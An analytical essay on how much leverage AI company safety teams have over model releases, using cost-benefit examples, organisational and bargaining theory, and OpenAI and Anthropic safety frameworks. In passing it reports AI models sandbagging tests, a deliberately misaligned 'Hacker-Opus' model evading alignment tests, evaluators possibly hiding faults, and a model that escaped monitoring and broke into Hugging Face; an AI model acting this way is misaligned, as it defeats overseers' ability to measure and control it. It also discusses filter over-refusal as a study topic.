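Many safety staff took the job because they think the danger is real. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He was writing in support of Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

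Whether to delay a particular model depends on how much the delay would lower the risk, so a belief like Hubinger's doesn't settle the question. Someone could think that AI is extremely dangerous in general and also that two more weeks of testing on this model would achieve nothing.

Safety staff also have their careers at stake. An evaluator who approves a model that then causes a disaster may be blamed for years, both inside the company and by researchers elsewhere. One who keeps raising alarms over harmless models also loses credibility, but more slowly. Evaluators therefore have a reason to ask for delays when they have concrete evidence, such as a failed test, and to keep quiet about vague worries, even justified ones.

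Safety staff may also keep quiet for tactical reasons. Suppose an evaluator has doubts about the current model but expects a much more dangerous one in six months. If she fights this release and turns out to be wrong, leadership may not listen to her next time, so not contesting it could be the sensible choice. But an even more dangerous model will probably follow the next one, so she can always find a reason to save her influence for later.

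Owning shares, however, gives staff a financial reason to oppose a delay. Anthropic's listing was set to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper. Safety staff have the same kind of stake in the company's success as their colleagues in sales, so a delay they recommend could make them poorer.

A delay's direct effect on the value of an employee's shares is tiny. The Paypers puts Anthropic's market value at about $1.3 trillion after the first day of trading, so a delay that cost the company $140 million would lower that value by roughly 0.01%. An imaginary safety researcher with $3 million in shares would lose about $320. If investors took the delay as a sign that Anthropic was falling behind and the share price fell 5%, she would lose $150,000.

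Her shares would also fall if the model caused a disaster, so they give her a reason to care about risk, but more about harm to the company than harm to everybody else. Pledging shares to charity only partly removes this conflict, because a donor still wants the gift to be worth a lot. Anthropic employees also get special shares that carry votes on certain limited matters, and thezvi reports that how many they get depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged.

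### An illustrative example

In a hypothetical example, a safety team asks for 14 more days of testing. Each day costs the company $10 million, so the delay costs $140 million. The team fears an accident that would do $10 billion of harm, and the delay lowers the probability of that accident by *p*.

For society as a whole, the delay is worth it when *p* × $10 billion is more than $140 million, that is, when *p* is above 1.4%. If the company would bear only a tenth of the harm, $1 billion, through lawsuits, lost customers and repairs, the delay is worth it for the company only when *p* is above 14%.

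| Fall in the probability of harm (*p*) | Expected harm avoided | Company's share of that | Who gains from the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | $10 million | Neither society nor the company |
| 5% | $500 million | $50 million | Society, but not the company |
| 20% | $2 billion | $200 million | Both |

If everyone agrees that *p* is 5%, a safety team focused on society's interests will ask for the delay, and leadership focused on the company's interests will refuse it. Both sides have read the evidence correctly, and more testing would resolve their disagreement only if it moved *p* below 1.4% or above 14%.

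A cost of $10 million a day is plausible for a large company, since it is between 5% and 6% of Anthropic's daily revenue in the third quarter. The assumption that the company bears a tenth of the harm is shakier. A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would wipe out $13 billion of market value, more than the total harm from the accident in the example. If investors reacted like that, leadership would have a stronger financial reason to wait than society does.

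The gap between the company and society widens for very large harms, because shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares. If an accident did $100 trillion of harm, the delay would be worth it for society at a *p* of about 1.4 in a million, while shareholders with $1.3 trillion to lose would need about 108 in a million. Leaders would also have to live through such a catastrophe, so they may care about it far more than their shareholdings suggest. But nobody can measure a probability of one in a million for an AI model, and at these stakes the formula would justify almost any delay, even one with no measurable effect. The formula works better for accidents of a size that people have some experience of.

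The calculation for society is also too simple. If some customers buy from a rival during the delay, the company loses that revenue but society mostly doesn't. But customers usually get more value from a product than they pay for it. If they would have gained an extra $10 million a day from the new model, the delay would cost society $280 million and *p* would have to be above 2.8%.

### Whose mistakes get noticed

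When a company delays a harmless model, everyone can see the missed launch date and the lost sales. Delaying a dangerous model to fix it may look just as unnecessary, because no accident follows. The safety team can point to a success only if the extra testing finds a specific flaw, so a manager who judges the team by visible results will tend to conclude that it asks for too many delays.

Filters have the same problem, because people complain when they are refused, but nobody writes to a company to say that a filter stopped an attack on them. In September 2026, Anthropic loosened some safeguards on its Fable and Mythos models because customers complained that the models refused too many legitimate requests. The company said the safeguards would intervene 85% less often on medical and biology questions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session,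 Axios reports.

Anthropic may still have been right to listen. The old filters may have been poorly targeted, and the new ones may catch just as many dangerous requests. The two percentages can't settle this because they measure how often the safeguards intervene, not how often they are right to. The approaching listings also didn't push both companies the same way. While Anthropic was reducing its interventions, OpenAI was limiting Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers and warning that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work.

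### When caution does harm

Safety staff face the opposite problem. They can expect blame for a harmful release but little credit for a useful one, which is the basis of the argument against giving them a veto. Even sincere staff may ask for more caution than the evidence supports, because they spend their days looking at what could go wrong.

The unseen benefits of a release could be large. Anthropic tells investors that AI could bring leaps in curing diseases and make every part of the economy more productive. A defender of a 14-day delay can answer that the cures would arrive only 14 days later, whereas some harms are permanent. That is a good answer for one short delay, but it is weaker if short delays add up to a year, or if people the model could have helped save die in the meantime.

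The calculation is harder when protective tools are involved, because delaying them can also cause harm. Suppose the delay in the example also keeps a security tool from defenders, which raises the probability of a different $10 billion accident by one percentage point. The delay would then be worth it for society only if *p* were above 2.4%, instead of 1.4%.

How much protection a delay withholds depends on who would get the model, because attackers can use a widely available tool too. Anthropic says in its prospectus that in September 2025 it detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into about 30 targets, with a few successes. A staged release like that of Claude Mythos Preview can give defenders a head start, so a safety team worried about attackers doesn't have to keep the model from everyone. But the company has to choose the defenders,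 and small organisations with weak security are probably the least likely to be chosen. Those organisations lose the most from a long wait if attackers will soon have a similar model from elsewhere. Otherwise, a wide release could be what gives attackers the tool.

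## How much leverage does each side have?

A safety team has leverage over a release if leadership would lose something by going ahead without the team's approval. Leadership might lose time because nobody else can finish the tests, or lose credibility with the board, a regulator or a court. Leadership has leverage because it controls what the team needs for its work, such as computing power, staff and information. Leadership seems to have more leverage at present, and AI systems that do safety research may increase its advantage.

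### Power without rank

The French sociologist Michel Crozier described an early example of experts with more power than their rank suggested in *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), published in Portuguese as *O Fenômeno Burocrático*. They were maintenance workers in the factories of the French state tobacco monopoly. Rules settled nearly everything, including who did which job, so supervisors had few favours or punishments to hand out. But no rule could determine when a machine would break down or how long the repair would take, and only the maintenance workers knew how to repair it.

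If a machine stopped for more than an hour and a half, the production workers had to work harder to make up the lost output. If it stopped for longer, the factory could send them to unpopular jobs with less pay. They depended on maintenance workers who had no formal authority over them, and resented it. When Crozier asked supervisors whether the maintenance workers undermined their authority, only 17% said yes, but more than a third refused to answer.

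In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of the same book, Crozier concludes that people who control a source of uncertainty have power over those it affects, and have more of it when almost everything else is predictable. A safety team is in a similar position if leaders can't find out for themselves whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But an AI company also faces uncertainty about whether a training run will work, whether its chips will arrive and what its rivals will release. The safety team controls only one of many uncertainties, so the comparison with the tobacco factories probably overstates its power.

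The maintenance workers' power also came from how the monopoly organised its work. Crozier notes that other factories, in France and abroad, handled similar breakdowns much better. The workers were uneasy because everyone expected a reorganisation that might end their privileges.

Rules can give subordinates some power too. Crozier describes French public employees who protested by following every rule to the letter, which brought the work almost to a halt. A safety team could try something similar by insisting on every step in the company's safety framework. At OpenAI, the rule against filibustering would limit how long it could do this.

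In *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (1971), the British researcher David Hickson and four colleagues developed Crozier's idea into a general theory. They proposed that a department's power depends on a combination of how well it copes with uncertainty, how central its work is to other departments, and how hard it is to replace. By this account, a safety team that produces excellent tests could still have little power if the launch doesn't have to wait for the results.

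The researchers tested the theory in small breweries and then in packaging factories, where the departments were easy to compare. Hickson recalls in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989) that the project produced clear results. The test, published in 1974, found that coping with uncertainty mattered most to a department's power, although the most powerful departments also did well on the other measures.

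Later support was weaker. In *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, Saunders (1990) used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support for a modified version of the theory. Clegg's *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power* argues that the 1971 theory is open to the same kinds of criticism as earlier theories of its type, including that they neglected how power works inside organisations. This neglect is a serious problem for applying the theory to AI companies, because leaders there can change which team is central. OpenAI, for example, has reorganised its safety teams repeatedly, whereas a brewery is likely to keep the same basic departments for years.

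### When leaders follow advice they could reject

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains why a boss may accept recommendations she has the right to refuse. In its model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates. If the boss learns which project suits her best, she picks it. If only the subordinate learns anything, he recommends his own favourite, and the boss accepts because choosing blindly could be worse. If neither learns anything, they do nothing.

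The boss learns the facts with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. The boss's own favourite is worth *B* to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth only a fraction of that on average, *α*, which is larger when their aims are closer. Her expected payoff, before subtracting the cost of her own investigation, is:

*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*

Suppose leadership has a 20% chance of learning the facts and the safety team has an 80% chance. Leadership then gets its own choice 20% of the time and follows the team's recommendation 64% of the time. In the remaining 16%, nobody knows enough to act. If leadership raises its own chance to 60% by hiring advisers who can check the tests, it follows the team only 32% of the time.

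A subordinate has less reason to investigate when his boss checks more often, because his work affects the decision only when she hasn't found the answer herself. A chief executive who sets up a second evaluation team to check the first might therefore get less effort from the first.

According to Aghion and Tirole, subordinates may also share less information when the boss has formal authority and very different aims, because they fear how the boss will use what they say. For instance, an evaluator might be reluctant to identify the smallest fix that would make a model acceptable if she expects leadership to make that fix and ignore her other concerns.

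A safety team's leverage also depends on the type of evidence it has. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify, from soft information, which the other party has to take on trust. A recording of a model breaking out of its sandbox is hard information, while a researcher's suspicion that the model is hiding its abilities is soft and easier for leadership to dismiss.

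Aghion and Tirole's model fits a release decision poorly in one important respect. They assume that a boss who knows nothing would rather do nothing, because at least one possible project would be very bad for her. Leadership at an AI company may instead prefer to launch unless someone proves that the AI model is dangerous. A safety team that can't reach a conclusion would then have no real authority. It would have more under a rule like Google DeepMind's from 2025, because missing evidence would delay the launch.

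Time pressure can help or hurt a safety team. Aghion and Tirole expect urgency to strengthen subordinates, since the boss has less time to check their work. But a safety team that can't finish its tests has little to report. Directors can run out of time too. Aghion and Tirole also observe that directors who don't get involved until they receive the documents usually have to approve the annual report. OpenAI's part-time board committee could face the same problem if it first hears about a risk in launch week.

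### What the team's approval is worth

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to estimate what each side would get from a negotiation. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he listed conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet, such as that neither side could do better without making the other worse off. He proved that the only agreement that meets them all is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, measured from what each would get without a deal. If the sides can transfer value to each other one for one, they split the total gain equally.

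In a hypothetical example, a release is worth 100 to leadership if the safety team formally approves it, but 80 if leadership overrides the team, because objections, resignations or later lawsuits may make the release less valuable. The team gets nothing from an override. An agreement therefore creates a gain of 20, which the two sides split equally, so the team gets concessions worth 10. If each extra day of testing is worth 2 to the team and reduces the release's value to leadership by 2, the team gets five days.

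| Situation | Value of an override to leadership | Gain from agreement | Concessions to the team | Extra testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80 | 20 | 10 | 5 days |
| The team becomes easier to replace | 95 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 days |
| A law makes the sign-off necessary | 40 | 60 | 30 | 15 days |

The evidence about the model is the same in all three cases. The team gets 12 times as much testing in the case with the law as in the case where it is easy to replace, only because overriding the team is less attractive to leadership.

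The example assumes that both sides know all these values, have equal bargaining skill, keep their promises and care only about this release. It also treats the team as one person, although real teams disagree among themselves. Nobody at an AI company can put a reliable number on an override. The example is useful for showing which way a change would push the result, but not for predicting how many days a real team would get.

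The result also depends on how much the team fears an override. Suppose the team thinks the untested model is dangerous, so an override is worth −10 to it instead of zero. Agreement now creates a gain of 30, and an equal split gives the team 15 of that. This raises its payoff from −10 to 5, which is only two and a half days of testing. A team that cares more about preventing an unsafe release can end up with less testing, because it has more to lose without a deal.

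The safety team's bargaining position improves when leaders find the tests useful. If what leadership learns from each day of testing reduces its net loss per day from 2 to 1, the Nash solution in the starting case is ten days instead of five. This gives a safety team one reason to choose tests that also help product staff, such as tests that show why a model fails at customers' tasks. But the team may then neglect a rare danger that customers would never notice.

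### Why a better job offer seldom delays a release

Safety researchers can often find work elsewhere, but this usually gives them more power over their pay than over a release. If a researcher leaves, the company loses her future work but keeps the model it has already trained. Leadership can therefore offer her a raise to stay without delaying the release.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky, 1986) separates what people get while the negotiation continues from what they get if they leave for good, which is their outside option. An outside option worse than the expected deal makes no difference, because nobody would believe a threat to take it.

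In the example's starting case, the safety team expects concessions worth 10. If its members could leave for jobs worth 5 to them, they would still get 10. If the jobs were worth 12, leadership would have to offer 12 to keep them, and would be willing to because the remaining 88 is more than the 80 it would get from an override. But leadership could pay in salary instead of offering testing days. Researchers who care mainly about the release might refuse the money, but they would then have to believe that leaving would do more good than staying.

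Whether leadership can launch during the argument matters more. If it has to wait for an agreement, it loses money every day and has a reason to settle. Otherwise, the team can't put pressure on leadership by holding out.

A researcher's departure can still affect a release if it means leadership would gain less by overriding the safety team. She might be the only person who understands an essential test, or her colleagues might follow her. In these cases her power comes from what the company would lose, and a generous offer from a rival matters only because it makes her more likely to leave.

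Companies can also protect themselves by employing several people who can do the same work. In *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts* (1996), Lars Stole and Jeffrey Zwiebel analyse a company that bargains with each employee separately and renegotiates with the rest whenever someone quits. They find that such a company has a reason to hire more people than it otherwise would, because each additional employee weakens the others' bargaining positions.

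Suppose a launch is worth 60 to a company with no evaluators, 98 with one and 100 with two. A single evaluator would add 38 and get half of that, 19. If the company hires a second, losing either one would lower the launch's value by only 2, and the equal-split rule gives each evaluator only 7. Together they get 14, less than one evaluator would get alone. If they agreed to stay or leave together, losing them would lower the launch's value by 40, and they would get 20 between them. A larger safety team can therefore do more work and still have less leverage, unless its members act together.

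### What leadership controls

Leadership can change the safety team's bargaining position without dismissing anyone or rejecting a recommendation. The most direct way is to control its compute, because the team can't produce hard evidence to persuade a sceptical executive if it can't run tests. Leadership can also change the team's headcount, which determines how many dangers it can investigate at once and how long each test takes.

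Leaders also control information, including when the team gets a near-final model and when it learns the launch date. An evaluator who hears about a launch a week beforehand has almost no room to negotiate. Companies do have good reasons to restrict access, since a leak could help rivals or thieves. Leaders can also influence which objections people raise by choosing whom to hire and promote, and they can reorganise the company to move safety staff closer to the decision or further away.

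OpenAI's Superalignment team shows how difficult it can be to hold leadership to a promise about resources. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, led by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over that period.

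The promise covered a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had already secured, though many people took it to mean a fifth of all the company's computing power. If OpenAI's total compute had then increased tenfold, the promised amount would have been only 2% of the new total. OpenAI also didn't say in the announcement how it would spread the compute over the four years, so it was hard to show in any one month that the company had broken its promise.

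The team lasted less than a year. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and had found it harder and harder to do its research. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen anonymous sources, that the team never received the promised compute and that leadership repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

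The claim that the team was short of compute is credible because Leike, who led the team, made it under his own name. Still, the sources may have had grievances, and OpenAI never published figures that would settle the matter. It is less clear whether leadership broke its promise of compute or intended to provide most of it later. The difference mattered little to the team, which could not enforce the promise either way.

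OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research. In October 2024 it disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were ready for much more capable AI. In February 2026 it disbanded a small Mission Alignment team and gave its leader, Josh Achiam, the new job of chief futurist. It reportedly broke up its Preparedness team by August, though OpenAI disputes this.

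One reason to spread safety staff around a company is that someone who works beside the people training a model may notice a problem months before a separate evaluation team would. But staff who are spread out find it harder to take a common position, and each of them may report to a manager with a launch to deliver. Leadership can then bargain with them one at a time, as in Stole and Zwiebel's model.

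Reorganisation can also strengthen safety work, as Anthropic's transfer of technical employees in November 2026 may do. More people can run more tests, and some of the newcomers may have strong relationships with product or research leaders. How much leverage they add will depend on whether Anthropic's leaders wait for their results.

### When the staff defeated the board

OpenAI's employees once forced its board to back down, even though the board had formal authority over the company. On 17 November 2023, the board removed Altman as chief executive. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Even Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, signed it. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

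The board had the right to choose the chief executive, but using that right would have left it in charge of a company with almost no staff. Microsoft had offered to hire everyone, so the employees could have continued much of their work together. The board couldn't replace hundreds of people in a week or weaken the group by bargaining with its members one by one.

Many employees also had a financial reason to sign. They were expecting to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would probably have ended that deal. Loyalty to Altman and distrust of the board's explanation also encouraged people to sign, though nobody can say how much each motive contributed.

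A safety team that wants to stop a release has few of these advantages. It is a small part of the company, other employees may lose money if the release is stopped, and its members' leaving for a rival won't necessarily delay the model they were worried about. It would have leverage similar to what employees had in November 2023 only if engineers and researchers from other teams joined it. The letter also isn't evidence that employees generally use their power to make a company more cautious, since they used it to restore a chief executive the board had removed.

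### Are safety researchers becoming easier to replace?

Experienced safety researchers are still scarce. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worldwide were doing technical AI safety research full-time across companies, universities and nonprofits. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, it offered $555,000 a year plus shares.

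These figures are about a year old, and neither measures leverage over releases. A high salary shows that a company would rather pay someone than lose them, but the company could still launch without that person. Salaries are therefore weak evidence of how a dispute would end.

AI systems have already taken over parts of safety work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data, and tried to improve the model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once without damaging its general abilities.

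The best methods significantly reduced all ten problems. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used, to longer test conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Giving the agents ideas from human researchers to start with didn't improve their results. Chen and colleagues take this to suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on this kind of work.

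The title limits the result to "well-characterized" failures. Public benchmarks already existed for these, so the agents could see whether a change had helped. Someone still has to discover new kinds of failure, decide whether a benchmark measures the right thing and judge how much remaining risk is acceptable. The experiment fits Crozier's observation that experts keep their strong position only as long as nobody can reduce their work to a routine. Reducing known failures is becoming routine, though discovering new ones isn't yet.

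*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), an Apollo Research report, collects evidence on how much AI companies have delegated to AI agents. It divides the work into carrying out tasks, reviewing the results and making decisions. By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday.

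Review has also been automated quickly. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that humans therefore review about 0.0001% or less of agent activity. AI agents also help create the tests for new models and analyse the results. Decision-making is the least automated part, and humans still make the important go/no-go decisions.

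Apollo sells evaluations and wants governments to require more transparency, so it has an interest in describing this trend as urgent. But most of these figures come from the companies themselves, which makes them more credible. The low review rate shows that leadership no longer needs a large human team to review most of what the agents do. It doesn't prove that oversight is poor, since people may be reading the most suspicious records.

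Automation could temporarily give the remaining people more leverage. A development process can't run faster than its slowest step, so waiting for human approval holds up more work as everything around it speeds up. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic reports that Claude's working sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. If a release also has to wait for a safety researcher, her approval becomes more valuable, but leadership then has more reason to automate her job or remove the requirement.

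A company might also need human experts because it can't trust AI systems to evaluate one another. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish Anthropic's ordinary models from "Hacker-Opus", a model deliberately given bad training. An AI evaluator might share the faults of the model it tests, or even hide them. That is a good reason to keep people involved, but it gives a safety team leverage only if people are better evaluators. Hickson and colleagues theorize that power comes from coping with uncertainty. If human researchers can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one either, leadership may decide it has no reason to wait for them.

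Even a team with little leverage can achieve something. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that about ten concerned employees could reduce the risk at a company whose leaders mostly ignored it, if they chose measures that placed little burden on the company. In the Nash example, a team that is easy to replace gets concessions worth only 2.5. That isn't enough for a two-week delay, but it could be enough for a monitor that reduces leadership's payoff by 1 and doesn't delay the launch.

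## How are safety thresholds set, and why do they move?

A safety team with little leverage over a finished model may get better terms by negotiating months earlier, before anyone knows how the model will do in tests. Leadership gives up little by agreeing to a capability threshold at that stage, because nobody knows which product it will delay. Once the threshold delays a product, leadership has a reason to change it.

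In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised companies to set thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause development or release if the safeguards weren't in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that all three set conditions for halting and that the companies might update the policies as they learned more about the risks.

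### Why agree before the results exist?

Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, which arises when the best plan to announce today may no longer be best when it is time to act. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government doesn't want anyone to build houses on a flood plain. It could announce that it will never pay for flood defences there, but once people have built houses, its best choice is to protect them. People who foresee this will build despite the announcement.

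Something similar can happen when a company announces that it will hold back any model that reaches a threshold until the safeguards are ready. Product managers who expect leadership to release the model regardless sign up customers for the planned launch date. If tests then show that the model has reached the threshold, leadership has a real reason to release it before the safeguards are ready, because customers are expecting it.

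Suppose again that a company loses $10 million for each day of delay. It promises to delay by 90 days any model that reaches a threshold, which would cost $900 million. If leadership thinks the next model has a 10% chance of reaching the threshold, the promise has an expected cost of $90 million. The promise may help the company recruit researchers and reassure governments. If those benefits are worth $150 million, it looks like a good deal.

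By the time the model reaches the threshold, the researchers have already joined, and keeping the promise costs the full $900 million. Leadership has a financial reason to keep it only if breaking it would cost more in lawsuits, resignations and lost trust.

Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how a negotiator can get a better deal by making a promise expensive to break. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house. He makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. A seller who knows about the bet can't push him above $16,000, because the price plus the forfeit would be more than the house is worth to him.

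A published threshold can help a safety team in the same way. If an evaluator asks for two more weeks, leadership can offer her one, but if she can point to a public rule that forbids the release, leadership has to follow the rule, break it or rewrite it, and staff and regulators may notice. Unlike Schelling's buyer, who can't cancel his bet, OpenAI's leadership can amend its own framework. Leadership can also commit itself, for example by announcing a launch date, which makes it harder for both sides to back down.

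A serious drawback of agreeing on rules early is that the company knows least at that point. It may test for the wrong danger, or choose a test that turns out to measure something harmless, so some later changes will be improvements. One clue to a company's motives is whether it changed a rule before or after it knew which model the rule would delay.

### What the thresholds say

A threshold usually describes a danger, a level of ability and the safeguards the company must have at that level. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines two levels, High and Critical, and applies them to three dangers. High capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", while Critical capabilities present a meaningful risk of "a qualitatively new threat vector". Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

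| Danger | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat from start to finish with the right equipment and no human help |
| Cyberattacks | The model automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and use of important security flaws | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
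| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or makes AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

Few of these definitions give a number that a tester could check. Staff have to decide how much help is "meaningful", how well protected a "reasonably hardened" target is, and how many systems count as "many". Even the fivefold speed-up in the last row depends on what counts as one generation of progress.

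For the biological threshold, staff compare the help a model gives with the help available from tools in 2021. This fixed baseline leaves less room for argument, because staff can't excuse a new model by saying that it adds little to last year's. If the baseline moved every year, a company could reach a very dangerous model through a series of small steps, none of which counted as meaningful.

The safeguard requirements leave OpenAI more discretion. The company promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a High model, which lets it stop before making them as small as possible.

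Suppose a filter blocks 95% of requests for help with a weapon. A product manager could reasonably call that sufficient. An evaluator could answer that someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once, if each attempt is independent. The product manager might then reply that monitoring would catch the person before the twentieth attempt. They agree on how well the filter works, but they can't use the framework's wording to settle who is right about the risk.

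At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet the required standard. A company could specify safeguards in a document long before building them. The framework separately requires safeguards during development, which narrows this gap, but the test is again whether they sufficiently minimise the risk.

Anthropic's 2025 thresholds used similar language. One was a model's ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The company has since changed its thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates since the previous report to the thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical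 weapons.

### Who has to prove what?

The burden of proof can matter as much as the threshold. For example, a company might set a threshold of 50% on a test of dangerous biological skills and find that its new model scores 42%. If the test has about 94 questions, the 95% confidence interval, which allows for luck in the choice of questions, runs from about 32% to 52%.

Under one rule, the company adds safeguards only if the testers show that the model has reached the threshold. They haven't, so the company can release the model without extra safeguards. Under another rule, the company adds safeguards unless the testers can rule out that the model has reached the threshold. They can't, because the interval includes 50%, so the company must add safeguards.

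The rules disagree about any model whose interval includes the threshold. The size of the test determines how many models that is:

| Questions in the test | Safeguards required if "shown to have reached it" | Safeguards required if "cannot rule it out" |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Score above about 70% | Score above about 30% |
| 94 | Score above about 60% | Score above about 40% |
| 376 | Score above about 55% | Score above about 45% |

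The rule also affects who wants more testing. If the safety team has to show danger, a short test helps leadership, because the model would need a very high score to trigger safeguards. If safeguards apply whenever the team can't rule danger out, leadership has a reason to pay for a longer test. In the example, about 53 more questions would bring the top of the interval just below 50% if the score stayed at 42%. A few more days of testing might then cost leadership less than the safeguards.

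A confidence interval covers only one kind of uncertainty. The model might score 55% with better instructions or tools, and an attacker would have months to find them. It might also be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. OpenAI's framework recommends dealing with sandbagging either by using a testing method that overcomes it or by setting a "conservative upper bound" on the model's real ability. This moves the burden of proof towards leadership, but someone still has to choose the upper bound.

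Neither rule is right for every danger. If all true scores were equally likely before the test, a result of 42% would leave about a 6% chance that the model's true score is 50% or more. If safeguards would prevent $1 billion of expected harm from a model above the threshold and none from a model below it, that 6% chance would make them worth about $60 million to society. This would justify a $20 million filter but not a $100 million delay. For a danger that could kill millions of people, even a much smaller chance would justify the delay.

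### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

Anthropic used the stricter burden of proof when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and Opus 4 was its first model released under ASL-3, which included stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and measures aimed narrowly at stopping people from using Claude to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, although it had ruled this out for every earlier model. It had not determined that Opus 4 had passed.

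In one of Anthropic's experiments, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with Opus 4 and some with only the internet. Those with the model scored about 2.5 times as high. This was a large improvement, but it was hard to interpret because the experiment scored plans and couldn't show how many participants would have succeeded in a laboratory.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks on its own virtual computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the model as High and switched on the corresponding safeguards.

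This kind of precautionary classification can suit both sides. The safety team gets its safeguards without winning an argument about the evidence, and leadership gets its launch without waiting for studies that could take months. But it works this smoothly only when the safeguards are ready and affordable. If Anthropic hadn't prepared the ASL-3 measures beforehand, the same doubt about Opus 4 would have meant a delay, and leadership would have had a stronger reason to dispute it.

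A company can also make the required safeguards easier to meet. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, pointed out that Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard about a week before announcing that the standard was in use. The new version no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that handle the model weights. It may have been more realistic, but by then Anthropic must have had a good idea of which model it would apply to. The episode fits the time-inconsistency problem because the company was cautious about the threshold but relaxed what it had to do on reaching it.

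The break-in at Hugging Face shows the risk of waiting for proof that a model is dangerous. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's account in Constantin's report, OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made its new monitoring mandatory for all RL on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. To apply this threshold, staff only have to compare a new model with an existing one, which is much easier than proving that the new model could cause a catastrophe.

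### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In its April 2025 rewrite of its safety framework, OpenAI added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model above "medium" risk. The change was smaller than it sounds because the earlier score took safeguards into account. Under both versions, OpenAI could release a dangerous model if it had reduced the risk enough.

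OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the rewrite as focusing more sharply on the most important risks and setting stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" them. The company also set conditions on the clause about rivals. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, satisfy itself that overall risk wouldn't increase, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* also describes the condition on overall risk.

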